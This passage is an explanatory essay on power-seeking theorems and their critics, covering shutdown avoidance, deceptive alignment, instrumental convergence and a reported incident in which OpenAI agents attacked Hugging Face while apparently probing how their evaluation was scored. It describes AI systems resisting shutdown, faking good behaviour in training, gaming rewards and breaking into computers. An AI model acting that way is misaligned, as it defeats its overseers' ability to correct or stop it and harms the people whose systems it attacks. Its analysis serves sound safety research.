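*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to connect the theorems to training. It assumes that an agent learns some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals can meet this condition. In the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end, so an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves just like one whose goal is to reach the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, a trained agent ignored it and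 ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't get back to any state it visited in training. The training data don't constrain how its goal ranks the new states, so we can shuffle their rewards and get other goals that fit the training data equally well. If shutting down is best under one of these goals, we can make carrying on best by swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could keep returning to.

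If n states are suitable for such a swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, ignoring ties. This lower bound is three-quarters for three suitable states, as in the corridor, and 99% for 99. The number of suitable states rises with γ, because repeated visits outweigh a single reward only if the agent cares enough about the future. A state ten steps away where the agent can stay is suitable only if γ is above about 0.82.

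Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, including that no reward is negative. This assumption matters because, in their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but collects the reward for any other state each time it revisits that state. If every reward were negative, an agent that kept running would accumulate penalties forever, so shutting down would usually be best. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent that is off keeps receiving the reward for being off. A theorem about shutdown therefore depends partly on how the model rewards being off.

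The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all the compatible ones. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt this, because many strange goals would have fitted that agent's training, but it learned to do something simple. Neural networks tend to treat similar situations similarly, whereas shuffling the rewards assumes that the value of one new state is no guide to the value of another. A learned goal can still be unsafe, since the agent was wrong to run past the coin. So n/(n + 1) is a share of the possible goals, not an estimate of how often trained agents will resist shutdown.

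### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections to using the theorems as evidence of existential risk.

- Premise shifting: the theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, but the strong thesis is about disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from being in a better position to save them.
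- The wise fool problem: the argument assumes agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity, but models them as simple reinforcement learners that can't reflect on why they shouldn't.
- Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, who will not choose goals at random.
- Threat durability: a danger matters much less if designers can easily remove it.
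- Amorality: the agents in the models have little moral understanding or motivation, so the results may not apply to agents that have more.

Premise shifting is a serious objection to the strong thesis. Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by holding illegitimate power over them, by taking away their ability to build a good life, or by leaving them with no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A robot that prefers a hall with three rooms to an off room does none of these.

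The wise fool problem is less convincing as an objection to the mathematics. A reward function can give enormous weight to human welfare, and the theorems also cover the best policy for that function, however hard that policy is to find. But rewards that depend only on the current state can't easily represent some moral concerns, such as whether people consented to a change, unless the state includes a record of how it came about.

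Thorstad uses an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares to show why designer neutrality matters. Their model is a universe divided into regions, where an agent can use up one region's resources to improve another. If the agent gives the region where people live a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 2, it gains by stripping the first to supply the second. But if the designers reverse the weights, the same theorem implies that resources will flow towards people. The proof doesn't show which weights designers will choose, or whether a trained system will adopt them.

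Thorstad uses an imaginary place called Dreamland to argue that the threat may not last. Suppose we replace the robot's off room with a group of nine connected states, where the robot harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. There are now nine places to stay behind the left door and three behind the right. If each place has a different reward, the highest reward is behind the left door in three-quarters of the possible assignments. The reasoning that led the robot to avoid being switched off now implies that it should go through the left door and count sheep.

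If that prediction is right, designers can make AI systems safe by building Dreamlands. But a sophisticated agent might see that all nine states are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. A defender can reply that an agent's goals probably concern the outside world, where it can have much more influence if it stays active. This reply is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about rather than on the number of states.

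### Other ways an agent might have turned out

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad develops the point about designers into what he calls "motivational inertness". An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a man can help an old woman cross the road or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one.

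If the man can only help or rob her, helping is best under half of the possible ways to assign his values. If he can also blackmail or murder her, helping is best under only six of 24. But we wouldn't think that having these extra options made him less likely to help.

Rearranged values would be informative if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad argues that this is unlikely for an intelligent system that can learn about morality from reasonably good data. He also put a plan from one of Russell's examples to the language model GPT-4o, in which an AI gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what a capable agent would do because, as Thorstad says elsewhere, understanding a moral reason is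 different from being motivated by it.

He concludes that people who predict that AI will seek power should say exactly what they mean by power and how that kind of power leads to catastrophe. He also concludes that they need substantive assumptions about an AI system's architecture, its ability to learn and its training environment, a lesson he calls "nothing from nothing".

Thorstad draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew almost nothing about its desires. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found a tendency to preserve options and current goals and to leave less of the future to chance, but no general tendency to seek power in a worrying sense. Even the preference for options doesn't clearly threaten people, because an agent that disempowered humanity might lose options by having fewer other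 agents to interact with.

### What an unknown agent would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and Thorstad by defending part of the informal argument. He uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to an outcome. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts that coherence arguments show that they will. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any outcome over another.

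Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, an agent that cares at all about the outcomes is practically certain to choose it.

Some of Bostrom's examples follow from this with a little idealisation. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same results by doing nothing, so survival only adds possibilities. Free information also only adds possibilities, because an agent can ignore it.

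Gallow had warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his own results also imply that agents will sometimes take risks to gain power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it does nothing, 0.95 if it tries to gain power and succeeds, and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try if its chance of success is above about 53%. If it already expects 0.9 from doing nothing, it will try only if the chance is above about 95%. To predict whether an agent will try to gain power, we therefore need to know how satisfied it already is and how bad failure would be, as well as whether power would serve its goal.

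Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what a random agent will probably choose. The proof compares two abilities in a case with three possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets an agent raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. The table gives the expected utilities for two kinds of agent.

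| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome except one | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent prefers a veto and the second prefers a push, so which ability counts as more power depends on what an agent wants. Power is therefore not a single quantity that every agent would like more of, although the informal argument makes it easy to think of it that way.

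The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would rank anything above it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting what AI systems will do if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If they face many rivals, as people do, it may be much less useful.

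One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Seeking power means disempowering others only if the parties want different things and won't give way. That is plausible for humans and a misaligned AI, but it is an additional premise.

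### How defenders can reply

Defenders don't have to claim that AI systems are certain to seek power. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. If such tendencies are the default, developers may also find it hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed them, so the argument then depends on how reliable training is. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be, and says he has given no reason to regard the goals of real AI systems as random.

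In reply to the objection about designers, Turner and colleagues accept that designers will try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The many known cases of AI systems exploiting badly chosen rewards give this some support. Thorstad mentions an agent that had to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. He replies that such failures mostly involve simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe.

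*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a better reply because it doesn't depend on random goals. It argues that an AI with broad, misaligned goals would behave well in training as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind that behaviour. Once the AI noticed that training was over, it might seek power more openly.

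If this assumption is right, training could make power-seeking goals more common than they would be by chance. Thorstad asks for this kind of substantive assumption about training. But it applies only to a system that already has such goals and understands its situation well enough to act on them. The power-seeking theorems don't show how likely that is, so researchers would have to study trained systems to find out.

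### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. This fits the weak thesis, because knowing how a test is scored helps with many goals an agent might have while taking it.

The truth of the theorems doesn't depend on how any agent behaves, so the incident can't confirm them. The right door is best in 18 of the 24 assignments even if every robot takes the left one. The bridging premise, that training produces goals in roughly the proportions counted in the theorems, does need evidence. Hundreds of agents took part in the incident, but they had similar training and influenced one another, so their behavior provides little evidence about the range of goals that training can produce.

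The incident doesn't confirm the strong thesis either. An agent can learn how a test is scored without gaining lasting control over anyone, and it might stop investigating once it knows. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded high scores so often that the agents learned to look for the scoring system out of habit.

Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving similar agents many different goals, only some of which would be easier to achieve by breaking into other computers. If the agents broke in only when it helped, their behavior would fit instrumental convergence. If they also broke in when it was useless, they would look more like the model that picked up keys in a maze with no door.
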